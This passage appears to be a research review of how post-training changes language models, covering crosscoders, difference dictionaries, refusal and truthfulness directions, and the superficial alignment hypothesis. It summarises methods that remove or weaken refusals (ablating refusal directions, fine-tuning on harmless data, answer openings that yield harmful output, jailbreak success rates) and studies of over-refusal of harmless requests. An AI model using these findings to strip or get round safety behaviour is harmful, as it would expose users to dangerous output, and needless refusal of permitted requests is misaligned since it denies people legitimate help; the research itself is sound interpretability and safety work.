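Minder and colleagues confirmed through steering experiments that two of these latents affect the chat model's answers. They added each latent's direction to the model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for harmful instructions, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. With the stereotype latent, added at five times its highest normal strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times, the model then explained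 how to make cheese anyway.

### How much of the behaviour they explain

A latent can be new and easy to interpret without having much effect on the answers. Minder and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of many latents by patching. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added selected latents and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the next-token probabilities of this hybrid, p, with those of the full chat model, q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

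KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, and the result is zero if the two models agree exactly. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the answers.

With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens as over the full answers. Xiangyu Qi's group had reported the same pattern in 2024. The base and chat models differ most in how they begin an answer. Once the base model is given the chat model's opening, it can probably predict much of the rest.

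Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens. Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by score. Over the first nine tokens, the higher-scoring, more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by only 6%. The score therefore identifies latents that matter for behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder, where the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

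The crosscoder still misses a great deal. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that patching in only the reconstruction error closes 60% of the gap over full answers, as much as patching in the latents. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the error and the latents overlap, as the effects of different parts of the weight difference did in the maths experiments. Over the first nine tokens, the error closed much less of the gap than the latents did. The crosscoder therefore seems to capture how the chat model frames an answer better than how it continues one.

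These percentages cover only the gap that arises in the lower half of the network. The hybrid always uses the chat model's weights above layer 13, so it already includes any changes post-training made to those layers.

### The role of template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, although each turn of a conversation contains only a handful of these. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the chat model's complete activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The KL divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. This was as good as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents, so the template positions account for roughly half of the gap at the start of an answer. The comparison excludes the first token of the answer because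 the model predicts it directly from a template token, where the hybrid has the chat model's exact activation.

One likely reason is that the marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after the whole request and before any of the reply. This makes it a convenient point to combine information about the request and select a kind of answer. Chak Tou Leong's group reported in 2025 that refusal in chat models relies on information gathered at these tokens.

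Part of the effect may come from the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers. If it rarely or never saw them in training, its activations on the markers would be a poor starting point for any answer, safe or unsafe. But the template can't explain all the differences between the models. Jang and colleagues found that adding τ changed how randomly models chose between options even when the prompt contained no template.

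Safety and format are hard to separate at template tokens. The latent for harmful instructions has 27% of its activations on these tokens, and the latent for sensitive content has 48%. The shares for latents unrelated to safety are similar or higher: 50% for summaries, 59% for rewriting and 93% for requests for detail. A defence that preserved everything the chat model does at template tokens would probably protect refusals, but it would also make these other behaviours harder to change.

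### Dictionaries of differences

A more direct approach is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and fit an ordinary dictionary to the result:

Δh(x) = h_chat(x) − h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j + constant

Concepts that are the same in both models cancel out, so they no longer take up places in the dictionary. A difference dictionary's input is also half the size of a crosscoder's. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, where the crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers per token and the difference dictionary takes in 960.

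Dumas and colleagues trained a difference dictionary on the same layer of Gemma and repeated the patching experiment:

| Share of the KL gap closed | Crosscoder | Difference dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| By the reconstruction | 60% | 88% |
| By the reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

The difference dictionary also had many more chat-specific latents, but this doesn't seem to fully explain its advantage. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap. When Dumas and colleagues used only the latents in this smaller version with scaling ratios below 0.3, it closed 37%, while the much larger crosscoder closed between 10% and 20%.

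Subtraction removes a concept's starting strength. A concept that goes from 0 to 1 and one that goes from 1 to 2 produce the same difference, so the dictionary alone can't distinguish a new concept from a stronger one. Latent scaling can help because it also uses the base model's activations.

In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) used a similar dictionary to explain individual word choices. They looked for a token where the two models disagreed strongly, then calculated which latent would most reduce the disagreement if they added a little of it to the base model. In one example, the user had asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. In its refusal, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99%. The base model went on to translate the phrase in 92% of attempts after a quotation mark but in only 71% after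 "you", so a small difference in wording early in an answer can make a refusal more likely. Adding one latent raised the base model's probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence at that token.

Some of the other latents that Aranguri and colleagues found are not clearly about safety or style. Subtracting one removed role-play from the chat model's answers, while adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request that it would normally refuse. Another latent suppresses words. When the hybrid model offered to help with "any questions", it continued with "or concerns" in 42% of attempts, and steering with this latent reduced that to 2%. The team did this work in two weeks and calls the findings preliminary.

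### Why narrow training is easier to read

Much simpler methods work when the training covers a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret these averages, the researchers insert them into a prompt and see which words the model predicts, or add them to the model's activations and read the text it writes. A model trained on false baking advice predicted words such as "Culinary" and wrote about cakes, although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

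Tests of the method covered 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, all with known narrow training. An AI agent that saw the method's results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the input. Removing this shift from three models made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

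Chat training left little or no detectable trace of this kind. The training examples range from code to poetry to refusals, so no constant shift would help with all of them. The method is also unlikely to detect the effects of chat training because it is applied to the first tokens of web pages, which contain no chat template tokens and no requests to refuse.

The strength of a trace is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Ten of the narrow models were made by training two chat models separately on five sets of false facts. The researchers also compared these ten with the original base models, so that the difference included the effects of all the chat training. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well. Brief training on false facts was easier to see in the average difference than the entire change from text predictor to assistant.

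Ordinary crosscoders have the opposite weakness. When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma's chat model with a version trained further on medicine, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents that were exclusive to the medical model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, blame the bias towards shared latents, because a narrow change is rare and contributes little to the overall error. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and adds a second loss:

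‖Δh − Σ f_j (c_j − b_j)‖²

The sum includes only the reserved latents, so shared ones can't account for the difference. Some of the training data is answers that the original and fine-tuned models wrote to random prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

Delta-Crosscoder found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. An earlier design with reserved latents did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in about half. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy, every latent's relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences.

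None of the ten tests compares a base model with its chat version. In a narrow model, researchers know what the training was meant to teach and can check whether a latent matches. Researchers have no complete list of what chat training changes, so a method can produce convincing latents and still miss important changes. Dumas and colleagues make the same point about their comparison of dictionaries.

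### New concepts and repurposed ones

A concept labeled chat-only may have existed before post-training. Among the 109 decoupled pairs in the L1 crosscoder, about 60% fired mainly on different texts in the two models. The base model already had these concepts, in almost the same direction, but used them in other situations. Minder and colleagues call it a significant limitation that they cannot separate new concepts from repurposed ones.

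Kassem and colleagues found something similar in narrow fine-tuning. When they added a latent for harmful advice to the original model, before any fine-tuning, it gave harmful advice too. Its later layers could evidently already use the latent's direction, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed when that direction becomes active.

Latents labeled as shared can also differ between the base and chat models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% of the shared latents have base and chat directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less, an angle of about 26 degrees or more. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents and left the shared ones largely unexplored.

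### From activations back to weights

The detailed catalogue comes from one middle layer of a model with about two billion parameters. The Llama comparisons repeat the counts, but not the catalogue, in models of up to eight billion parameters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to a 20-billion-parameter model, but it compares finished models from different developers instead of a base model with its chat version. It also uses middle layers.

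Other layers probably contain other changes, and a dictionary for layer 13 can't show the ones that later layers make. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of the chat model, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions. When asked who had trained it, it named OpenAI and ChatGPT in the early stages, and it correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

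Even a complete set of dictionaries would give only an indirect view of τ. For a single weight matrix that receives the activation h, the difference between the two models' outputs is

W_chat h_chat − W_base h_base = V h_chat + W_base (h_chat − h_base)

The first term on the right is the effect of the change in this matrix. The second passes on differences from earlier layers and would remain even if V were zero. A latent at layer 13 therefore reflects changes in many matrices, and one change in an early layer can affect many latents. The result also depends on the texts. If post-training taught a model to respond to a rare trigger that is missing from the texts, the dictionary will not contain a latent for that response.

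The refusal latents show that the chat model distinguishes several kinds of harmful request, but not which entries or singular directions of τ are responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change the weights, for example by restoring selected neurons to their base-model weights and checking whether the latents still fire. Sun and colleagues did the reverse for format instructions, copying heads and neurons from the chat model into the base model.

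## Refusal and truthfulness in the two models

Researchers train a crosscoder to find whatever concepts the activations contain, but they train a probe to find the direction that tracks a concept they have chosen, such as whether a statement is true. If a direction from the base model also tracks the concept in the chat model, the concept probably predates post-training, so τ doesn't need to contain it.

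*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal. It mainly compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's chat version, and a version that the Allen Institute trained from the same base with the Tülu 3 SFT data. Knowledge and truthfulness changed little after post-training, but refusal changed a great deal.

### Difference-in-means probes

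The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

t = (average activation on true statements) − (average activation on false statements)

Both averages come from the same layer and token position. To classify a new statement, the probe multiplies each number in the statement's activation by the matching number in t and adds up the results. A high total means the activation resembles those of true statements. Researchers can also add t to the activations while the model runs. If the model then calls false statements true, the direction affects the answer and isn't merely correlated with it.

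For refusal, one average comes from harmful requests and the other from harmless ones. Subtracting one from the other captures every average difference between the two sets. If all the harmful requests were about chemistry and all the harmless ones about cooking, the "refusal direction" would partly encode chemistry. Du and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets that probably differ in subject and style as well as in harmfulness.

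### Knowledge and truthfulness

Du and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on both, copied one activation from the true statement into the false one, and checked whether the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token shows which activations affect the answer.

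The maps for the Llama base and chat models had correlations of 0.981 to 0.998 with each other on seven datasets. One dataset contained facts from the Tülu training data, so the result also holds for facts that appeared in post-training. For the base and SFT models, the lowest correlation was 0.979.

Part of this agreement follows from the design. The two statements are identical up to the name of the city, so copying the activation of a token before the name changes nothing. Copying the last token's activation near the end of the network transfers the answer in almost any model. The maps are informative between these points, where individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

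Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained models almost always worked, but those copied in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to preserve the base model's representations of facts and add new ones.

The truthfulness direction also transferred well from the base model to the chat model. Du and colleagues fitted each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. Averaged over the six test sets, the chat model's own probe correctly classified 92.7% of its activations, and the base model's probe correctly classified 93.2% of the same activations. The largest loss from using the base probe was 2.3 points. Adding the base model's direction changed the chat model's answers about as much as adding the chat model's own direction. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

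These tests measure only a narrow kind of truthfulness, which is how a model represents simple facts when asked to label them. A model could do this well and still flatter users or invent sources. One of the chat-only latents in Gemma responds to false statements by the user. The base model may already distinguish true from false, and post-training may teach it to react when a user gets something wrong.

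### Three refusal directions

Refusal directions from the three Llama models were much less interchangeable. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the other two. Du and colleagues then added each direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I cannot":

| Direction added | Refusals, base model | Refusals, SFT model | Refusals, chat model |
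|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | – | 100% | 98% |
| From the chat model | – | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction is of limited use afterwards. The chat model's 8% fits this conclusion, but the SFT model's 85% does not. The base direction was more effective in the SFT model than in the base model it came from.

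The gap between 85% and 8% shows that whether the base direction still works depends on the post-training recipe. It doesn't show what DPO did, because the two models come from separate training runs by different organisations. The paper's suggested explanation is that SFT left the model more prone to refuse and DPO then reduced this tendency in the chat model, but Meta's chat model did not go through the Tülu SFT.

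The SFT direction reached 98% in Meta's model. Two organisations trained the models on different data, yet the models' refusal directions are nearly interchangeable in this test. Since the models share only their base, the base probably influenced which direction both training runs used.

The results for other model families are mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the base direction to the chat model produced refusals for 9% of harmless requests, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the figures were 27% and 68%. The opposite test is to remove a direction and see whether refusals stop. In Qwen, removing the base direction from the chat model stopped refusals almost as well as removing the chat direction, while in Llama and Gemma it had little effect. The Llama SFT model kept most of its refusals even without its own direction, so its refusals probably depend on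 more than one direction.

### The chat direction in base models

Two earlier studies started from a direction in the chat model and looked for it in the base model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

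Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and measured how closely the activations of the corresponding base models matched them. Cosine similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They conclude that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal. This correlation shows that the direction tracks harmful requests in base models, but not that it makes them refuse.

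In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models harmful requests in a simple conversational format. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already somewhat selective. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing it stopped nearly all their refusals.

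Du and colleagues found that the base direction worked poorly in the chat model in these same two model families. The direction therefore transfers better from chat to base than from base to chat, and the choice of models can't explain the difference.

Some of these base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Kissane and colleagues note that the pretraining data of recent models may contain ChatGPT's answers or other synthetic text, so they also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It too refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly. Adding its own refusal direction often made it respond that it did not understand the request or could not help. Removing the chat direction did not stop its refusals. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changed the refusal mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the two newer models, though LLaMA 1 is also less capable,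 which could explain some of the difference.

The amount of refusal behavior that τ contains therefore depends on the base model's training data. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. According to a comment on the post, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format, and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant.

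### Recognising harm and declining to help

The three studies are compatible if recognising a harmful request and deciding to decline it are separate steps. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite several studies that separate the two inside chat models. A made-up example shows how this could produce all the results. Suppose one direction represents recognising harm and another, at right angles to it, represents declining. The average differences between harmful and harmless requests are:

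| | Recognising harm | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 0 |
| Chat model, end of the request | 2 | 0 |
| Chat model, start of the reply | 2 | 6 |

A difference-in-means probe at the start of the reply gives the chat direction (2, 6). Its cosine similarity to the base direction (2, 0) is only 0.32, so the two look quite different, as Du and colleagues found. But in the base model, harmful requests score 0.63 higher than harmless ones along the chat direction, because that direction partly encodes harmfulness.

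The chat model's score is also 0.63 higher at the end of the request. Arditi and colleagues compared the base and chat models at this point, on a newline after the request and before the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. This may be why the two looked so similar. In 9 of their 13 chat models, the most effective direction came from the last template token, just before the model replies.

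The example also explains why transfer works better in one direction. Adding (2, 6) to the base model pushes it strongly towards declining, and its later layers can evidently turn that into a refusal. Adding (2, 0) to the chat model only makes it represent the request as more harmful. Whether it then refuses depends on how strongly that representation leads to declining, which could differ between the Tülu model and Meta's.

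On this account, post-training mainly adds the link between the two steps. Recent base models already have part of this link, since Qwen and Gemma refused many harmful requests without any post-training, so τ only has to strengthen it.

In the weights, this is a rank-one change u hᵀ, as in the earlier example of two updates with the same output direction. Here h is the recognition of harm, which the base model already has, and u is the signal to decline. The true change may not be this simple, and a later layer could need several such links.

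### Openings that make a base model refuse

A base model can refuse selectively without any change to its weights if someone supplies the first words of its answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of an answer into two parts:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

When the researcher supplies the opening, the test shows only what the model can do after it. Wang and colleagues tried this on the Olmo 3 7B base model with XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them.

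Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse safe and unsafe requests alike, including a question about how to stop a Python process. Starting it with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" made the model refuse much more selectively, closer to Olmo's own chat model. It then reasoned about the request before answering, and 0.2% of its answers to unsafe requests were harmful. When the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" were different, the model tended to comply at once, and 42.4% of its answers to unsafe requests were harmful.

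Wang and colleagues had originally chosen the selective opening because it improved maths. It raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. That training raised the probability of opening with the full stop and blank line from 0.14 to 0.65. When the base model continued openings that the trained model had written, it scored about as well as the trained model, so for maths, much of what training changed was how the answer begins.

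Wang and colleagues did not test whether safety training works the same way, but there is some reason to think it does. Gemma's base and chat models also differ most at the start of an answer. If the base model can already refuse selectively after the right opening, a τ that makes this opening more likely would produce much of a safety-trained model's behaviour.

Olmo 3 is a favourable case because "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in its midtraining data. The researchers found no opening that improved maths performance in Llama 3.1 8B, so there may be no opening that improves safety in that model either.

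The difference in safety was hard to predict from the internal states. Both versions of "Okay" moved the activations closer to those of reasoning texts in the training data, but one led to harmful answers over 200 times as often as the other.

### How the training method shapes refusal

If post-training mainly links existing parts of the model, different training methods may link them differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using ordinary SFT, reasoning SFT, and ORPO (a form of preference training). Reasoning SFT also trained the model to explain why a request was safe or harmful before deciding.

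The table gives the share of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, that succeeded, and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models refused:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks succeeding | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma 2 9B: attacks succeeding | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen3 8B: attacks succeeding | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
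| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Models trained with ordinary SFT refused far too often, yet they were the easiest of the three trained versions to attack. With reasoning SFT, Gemma resisted most attacks and refused almost no harmless requests. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of a model's safety.

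In all three base models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning SFT. In Gemma's later layers, the SFT and ORPO directions were still similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.80.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the refusal circuit, the set of attention heads and MLPs that cause a refusal. They copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, and measured the effect on refusal. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. After reasoning SFT, the MLP in layer 31 had by far the largest effect, and after ORPO the effects were spread over many MLPs. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after SFT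 and after ORPO.

The researchers attribute these differences to the training objective. This is plausible for SFT and reasoning SFT, which used the same 20,000 prompts, although the reasoning adds a lot of text. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset and none of the 16,000 general ones, so some of its differences may come from the data.

Where safety is located in one chat model's τ is therefore weak evidence about where it is located in another's, even if the two share a base model. The component that causes refusals after SFT may matter little after preference training.

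### Restoring refusal with ten examples

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model stop refusing, and a handful of safety examples can make it refuse again. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chat models on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training. These are the shares of harmful requests that the Llama models answered:

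| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After, with the answer starting "I'm sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | – |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 2.1% |

In both model families, training on 10 safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

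Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the link between that recognition and refusal. To check this, they converted the activations at each layer into next-token scores. After fine-tuning, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. The effect of supplying "I'm sorry" also supports their argument, since those words contain no information about which requests are harmful.

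They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying, which they take as evidence that the change happens in that layer. However, the next token depends directly on that activation, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever in the network the damage was. The layer-by-layer scores and the quick recovery are better evidence.

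The recovery suggests that τ needs to hold very little for refusal itself. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful across the many kinds of request in the test, but they can restore its tendency to decline harmful requests if the remaining weights still let it identify them. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that a rank-one update can teach reasoning models to refuse.

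There are reasons not to take the number ten too literally. A model that refused every request would also score 0%, and the general tests that Guo and colleagues report for their recovered models do not measure whether the models refuse harmless requests. Ten examples may therefore have restored refusals without fully restoring the model's ability to distinguish which requests to refuse. The initial fine-tuning was also fairly destructive. It lowered the released Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 with only 100 examples.

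Estimating directly what τ must encode would require training the base model on the same ten examples. If the base model then refused as selectively as the chat model, almost everything needed for refusal would already be in the base weights. If it needed thousands of examples to do so, the quick recovery would mean that most of the safety training had survived elsewhere in τ.

### Where refusal and safety come apart

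Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared requests that a model should decline for safety with requests it can't answer because the information does not exist. They built 213 matched sets of four prompts, each with one request of each kind and an answerable version of each request. For example, a model might have to decline to find one person's phone number because it is private and another's because the person is fictional.

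In all six models tested, the directions for declining for safety and for saying "I don't know" had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. Adding a typical refusal direction to a model may therefore make both kinds of refusal more likely. This could be related to LLaMA 1's tendency to refuse by claiming not to understand.

Probes trained on safety refusals identified refusals due to missing knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on missing-knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds differed more clearly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it. A direction from the middle of the network could therefore capture the decision to refuse but miss much of the reason.

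The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained only to explain why they are declining with models whose training answers also include a stock refusal statement. The models trained with stock statements refused more harmless requests. Even a neutral stock opening that didn't mention safety increased these refusals compared with training on explanations alone. Some of the refusal behavior in τ may therefore be a learned association between certain words in a request and a stock opening.

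Most of these experiments count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase, so they measure wording. Arditi and colleagues also had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful, and the two measures sometimes disagreed. One model began with a standard refusal but then gave the harmful information. Another, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round without refusing. A refusal direction would not account for that safe answer.

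These probes therefore locate one part of safety in τ, the step from recognising a harmful request to opening with a refusal. A model can also do harm when nobody asks it to, for example by giving dangerous medical advice in reply to a sincere question. Comparing harmful and harmless requests would not reveal whatever post-training changed to prevent this, and a defence that perfectly preserved the refusal direction could still lose that change.

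## Persona, format and style

Besides refusing some requests, a chat model presents itself as a helpful AI, keeps a polite tone and organises its answers in a recognisable way. Base models can already imitate many characters and kinds of document because their training text contains them. Post-training may therefore mainly select one character and one manner of answering from those the base model can already produce, in which case τ would encode little more than that selection.

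### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training. Across 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%.

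Only 13 of the training examples involved harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of post-training token by token. The researchers had Llama 2 7B's chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

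These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always received the chat model's preceding words, so it never had to begin an answer or recover from its own mistakes. A single token can also decide whether an answer is right. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025), the chat model correctly added three bakery bills to get $694, but the base model, given the same working, preferred 8 as the first digit.

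### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If the base model needs only a cue, a prompt might replace post-training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt that describes a helpful and harmless assistant and gives a few model answers. The standard version has three examples, one of which responds to a question about torturing a friend. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful ones, both from 1 to 5:

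| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B base, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

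The 70B result with one example is the most striking because that example is a harmless question about renewable energy, so the description of the assistant must account for much of the gain in safety. The base model could follow that description without any change to its weights.

Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing post-training with a prompt everywhere. They say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need it.

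### Where style is not enough

Later work found that judges can mistake a good style for a good answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA model solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%.

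Raghavendra and colleagues also classified the mistakes of models trained on increasing numbers of maths examples. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. This contradicts the claim that a few examples bring out everything the base model can do. The extra examples may have taught a new ability, or they may have made an existing one more reliable.

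Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of post-training by changing only the base model's output layer, which turns the final activation into scores for the next token. They trained this layer to match the chat model's predictions and left everything before it unchanged. They also tested the URIAL prompt and fine-tuning on the LIMA examples:

| Llama 2 7B | Harm score (1 is best) | Truthful and informative answers | School maths |
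|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.84 | 34% | 3.7% |
| URIAL prompt | 1.29 | 41% | 4.9% |
| LIMA fine-tuning | 4.63 | 42% | 5.8% |
| New output layer | 1.00 | 66% | 14.0% |
| Chat model | 1.00 | 68% | 23.0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the safety gain but only about half of the maths gain. Since the layer can only reweight what the final activation already contains, the base model must represent harmful requests in a form that a linear layer can use. This agrees with the probe experiments, in which probes detected harm in base models before those models reliably declined harmful requests. Chen and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests, so the model with the new layer may refuse more of them than the chat model does.

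Fine-tuning on LIMA made a 7B model more harmful than its base, because the model learned to answer as an assistant and so answered harmful requests too. The 13 safety examples were evidently too few to prevent this, and the result was similar at 13B. Learning an assistant's format therefore doesn't by itself make a model safe, even though a short prompt or a new output layer can provide both the format and safety.

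### How much information post-training adds

These studies disagree partly because "superficial" has no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

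The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a LoRA update. Its length excludes the model and standard Python libraries. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's GSM8K score to 72.2%, while the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed much larger programs to reach its maximum scores, about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes for instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes added little.

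Post-training thus made good performance much easier to reach, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also raised the maximum score. In the smaller SmolLM3 3B, the best GSM8K score that any program achieved rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. A better program might close some of this gap, because the method can show that a program of a given length is enough but can't rule out a shorter one. Both models had also seen training data for these two benchmarks during post-training.

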